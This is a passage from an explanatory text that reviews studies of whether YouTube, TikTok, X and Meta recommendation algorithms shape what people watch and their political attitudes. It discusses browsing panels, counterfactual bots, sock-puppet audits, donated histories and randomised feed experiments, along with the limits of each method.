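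Reddit is a useful comparison because it had little personalised recommendation in these years, and its users mostly found forums for themselves. An analyst who saw the same jump on a site with a powerful recommender might easily have attributed it to the recommender.

### How viewers reach far-right videos on YouTube

YouTube has a powerful recommender, which critics have accused of leading viewers to extremist videos. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues looked for signs of this in the web browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. The data came from a panel run by the research company Nielsen, which recorded the pages people visited on desktop computers, both on YouTube and elsewhere.

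The researchers sorted 974 political channels into six categories, including one they call "anti-woke" for channels that define themselves by opposing progressive social movements. Far-right channels' share of all YouTube viewing time grew from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, while the number of people who mainly watched them fell slightly after 2016. To judge the recommender's part in this viewing, the researchers looked at the page each person had open just before each video.

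| Previous page | Far right | Anti-woke | Left | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 36% | 39% | 40% | 32% |
| YouTube homepage | 8% | 12% | 11% | 9% |
| Search | 6% | 7% | 10% | 14% |
| A channel's or user's page | 7% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| A website outside YouTube | 41% | 36% | 34% | 40% |
| Other | 2% | 3% | 2% | 3% |

They also compared people's viewing with their reading on other sites. Those who mainly watched far-right channels were three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right news sites. Finally, they checked whether far-right videos became more common as a session went on, which would happen if each recommendation were a little more extreme than the last. They found no such increase in sessions of at least 20 videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's viewing mostly reflects tastes they also show elsewhere on the web, though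 they say their evidence cannot rule out the recommender as a cause.

The entry routes understate how many views come from recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues count the homepage separately from recommendations, but YouTube fills it with recommendations too. Adding it to the first row gives 44% for far-right videos and 51% for left-wing ones. Some visits that seem to come from outside websites may also be recommendations playing in another browser tab. Far-right videos still appear to depend on recommendations a little less than left-wing videos do, which would be surprising if the recommender favoured the far right.

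A bigger problem is that the route by which someone reached a video doesn't show how she came to want it. Suppose YouTube recommends a far-right host to a viewer in March. By June she is typing his name into the search bar and reading his website. Her searches and outside reading are effects of the recommendation, but these tests treat both as signs that the recommender was not responsible. Knowing whether the visits to far-right sites came before or after the far-right videos would be more informative.

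The session test can only detect a recommender's influence within a single session. About 80% of sessions contained only one video, and a change in outlook over several months might not show up in any of them.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also looked at people who watched four or more far-right videos in one session. After that session, these people's far-right viewing rose by about 31 seconds a day more than that of similar people who had never watched more than one in a session. The researchers warn against a causal reading, because the binge may have resulted from an interest that was already growing.

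### Bots that replay a real person's history

Much of the same team later tried to separate the viewer's choices from the algorithm's. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts that began as copies of a real user.

1. The researchers took 120 consecutive videos from one person's history in a newer Nielsen panel, covering October 2021 to December 2022.
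2. Four bots, each logged in to its own account, watched the first 60 videos in order. They copied the person's viewing times and pauses at half length, up to a limit. At this point YouTube had the same information about the tastes of all four.
3. One bot, the control, went on to watch the person's other 60 videos.
4. The remaining bots followed recommendations for 60 videos. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
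5. The researchers compared how partisan the four sets of videos were, using channel scores based partly on Waller and Anderson's map of Reddit.

They ran this for 125 histories, repeating most of them. Histories dominated by far-right political content made up only about 1% of their sample, so they oversampled these, including 35 with low, 41 with medium and 17 with high levels of far-right viewing. The other 32 were centrist.

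For centrists, following the recommendations instead of the person's own choices made little difference, and all four bots watched fairly neutral videos. For far-right viewers, following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than following the person's own choices. Each far-right video among the first 60 in the viewing history widened this gap by 0.002 to 0.003, on a scale where one standard deviation is 0.08, so 30 such videos would widen it by roughly one standard deviation. The homepage recommendations were the most moderate. A test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

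The bots also help explain the binges. After watching several far-right videos close together, people went on to watch more partisan videos than YouTube would have recommended, and the gap was wider than usual. This suggests that their own interest drove the increase.

Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, reports that the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that February. She quotes co-author Manoel Ribeiro as saying that someone who randomly followed the algorithm "probably would consume less radical content" than they typically do.

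The four accounts were identical up to the sixtieth video, so the design isolates the algorithm's effect on viewing when it takes over from the user. This improves on the browsing panel, which could not show the recommendations people ignored. But few people choose videos at random. Suppose 3 of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far right. A bot that picks at random will watch a far-right video 10% of the time, so the sidebar moderates its viewing, but a viewer who always picks one of the three will watch only far-right videos.

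The control bot's path also doesn't show what someone would watch without a recommender, because the person it copies was using YouTube's recommendations in 2021 and 2022 and may have used them for years before. If the recommendations had already changed her taste, the bot replays that change, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues would count it as her preference.

Bots can show what YouTube offers to someone with a given viewing history, but because they have no attitudes, they can't show how watching those videos would affect that person's attitudes.

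In another experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after another 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. With a far-right history of 120 videos, the homepage adjusted more slowly. This lasting effect of past viewing on recommendations complicates the post-period method.

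These results apply to YouTube as it was in early 2023. YouTube changed its recommender substantially in 2019 and claimed that this cut viewing of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that nobody can now recreate the earlier version to test it, so the accusations against it may have been true.

### Audits and donated histories on TikTok

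TikTok's main feed, "For You", plays recommended videos one after another, and users watch each one or swipe past it. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the feed adapts to a user. They ran a sock-puppet audit, in which bots pose as people with invented interests. A language model classified each video from its description and hashtags. When a video matched a bot's interest, the bot rewatched it, liked it and followed its creator. The researchers then estimated when the feed began to show many more matching videos.

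| Bot's interest | Average number of videos before the increase | Share of all videos that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67% |
| Food | 140 | 52% |
| Both | 93 | 67% |

Most of the increases began within 200 videos, but the speed might differ for a political movement. The bots' interests were not political, partly because the topics had to be common enough for the bots to find quickly.

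The bots' interests were fixed in their code, but their logs look like those of people who discovered gaming in their first day or two on TikTok and soon watched little else. This kind of audit measures how a feed responds to an unchanging interest, and that response alone can make the viewing recorded in a log change over time.

Audit results can go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated parts of two earlier audits in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after one of them. The strongest signal had changed from following a creator to watching a video for longer. The average similarity between the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically had dropped from 35% to 10%.

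Some of these differences come from the methods, not from TikTok. The code for one of the original audits was incomplete and the other's was unavailable, so Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months rebuilding much of the work. They found that the choice of similarity measure could change the conclusions. When they requested their bots' data from TikTok under European privacy law, the viewing records were nearly complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. TikTok's recommender may never have received the missing likes and follows, which would make these actions appear to affect recommendations less than they do.

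Researchers can also study real people, who can use privacy law to download their viewing histories and then donate them. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 such histories. The average participant watched 332 videos a day, so the 200 videos in Baumann and colleagues' audit equal less than a day of viewing for that participant.

Software grouped the videos into 100 topics. On a typical day, a person's five main topics took up about half of their viewing time. Over six months, the five topics they watched most accounted for only 22%, because their main topics changed from day to day. Part of this difference is automatic, because each day's top five includes topics the person happened to watch more that day. But the difference still suggests that a short audit could mistake a passing concentration for a lasting one. A bot with a fixed interest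 in gaming would not reproduce these changes in topic.

Donated histories are also incomplete. Each viewing entry contains only a time and a link. Masood and colleagues inferred how long someone watched a video from the time of the next entry, so the last video before a break has no known duration. They could retrieve only about 70% of the videos, because creators had deleted some or made them private. Without logging propensities or a comparison group, an analyst cannot tell from the histories whether TikTok, the news or friends changed what a person watched, or whether the person's opinions changed as well.

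### Experiments that ask people what they think

Randomised experiments with surveys measure attitudes directly. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four such experiments, with nearly 9,000 participants, on a website that imitated YouTube. The researchers altered the recommendations to create the "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" that critics describe. According to the University of Pennsylvania, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering questions about their views.

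The altered recommendations substantially changed what people watched, but Liu and colleagues found that more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes in a test of less than half an hour. Viewing can therefore change a good deal without a measurable change in opinions, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring attitudes from a log.

The other experiments changed the feeds people used in everyday life. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed of some Facebook and Instagram users with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes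 or polarization.

An algorithm's effects may outlast it, so turning it off may not undo what turning it on did. Gauthier and colleagues therefore tested both changes on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and 24% of the participants had been using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned all participants to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 participants completed the final survey.

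The table shows the effects in percentage points. The first column of figures compares people who switched to the algorithmic feed with people who stayed on the chronological one, and the second compares people who switched the other way with people who stayed on the algorithmic one.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on (95% interval) | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
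| Considers the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

Turning the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events, turning it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. The shift is small, but it took only seven weeks. These comparisons group people by the feed they were assigned. About 85% said they had mostly kept to it, so the effect of actually using the feed is probably slightly larger.

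Neither switch significantly affected which party people identified with or their affective polarization, meaning how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other. Whether researchers find that X's algorithm changed attitudes therefore depends on which attitudes they measure.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the small effect of turning the algorithm off to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional news media. People who switched to it began to follow conservative activists, and people who switched away from it did not unfollow such accounts. Since the chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, it still includes posts from accounts that people found through the algorithm. The Facebook and Instagram result could have the same explanation.

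This would be a lasting effect of the recommender, but the new opinions might still fade if people stopped seeing the activists' posts. Participants answered the survey while they were still using their assigned feeds, so the results don't show whether this would happen.

The contrast between turning the algorithm on and off is also less certain than it looks. People who had left X's default feed before the experiment may differ from those who had kept it, and were perhaps easier to influence. The two sets of estimates are also closer together than their statistical significance suggests. The published p-values imply that turning the algorithm off could have reduced the Trump figure by up to 3.6 points and the Zelensky figure by up to 3.9. An effect of 3 points in each direction would fit both sets of results on both questions. The results for policy priorities are much less compatible with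 equal effects in both directions.

In a separate experiment on X, moving posts that expressed hostility to the other party up or down people's feeds changed their affective polarization. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre Spain, an expert cautions that the experiment took place at the most heated stage of the 2024 election and measured only short-term effects. Together with the seven-week experiment, this is good evidence that feeds can influence political attitudes. Their effect seems to depend on the content they promote.

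### Slow change

A short experiment can miss an effect that builds up slowly. If a feed shifted people's political attitudes by 0.01 standard deviations a month, the total shift after five years would be 0.6 standard deviations, five times the effect Gauthier and colleagues found. After seven weeks it would be only about 0.016, and an experiment would need around 60,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

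As in the urn world, experiments on existing users may also start too late to find an effect, because most participants have already used the recommender for years.

However, a short experiment that finds no effect is not evidence of a slow one, because researchers would get the same result if the recommender had no influence at all. The result does count against any account in which people change quickly. Small effects also do not have to accumulate. If the shift on X had continued at the same pace for five years, it would have reached about 4.5 standard deviations, which is absurd, so it must level off or fade at some point. An effect too small for a seven-week experiment to detect could do the same. Evidence of slow influence would be a larger difference between randomly assigned groups after a year than after a month, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to look for that.
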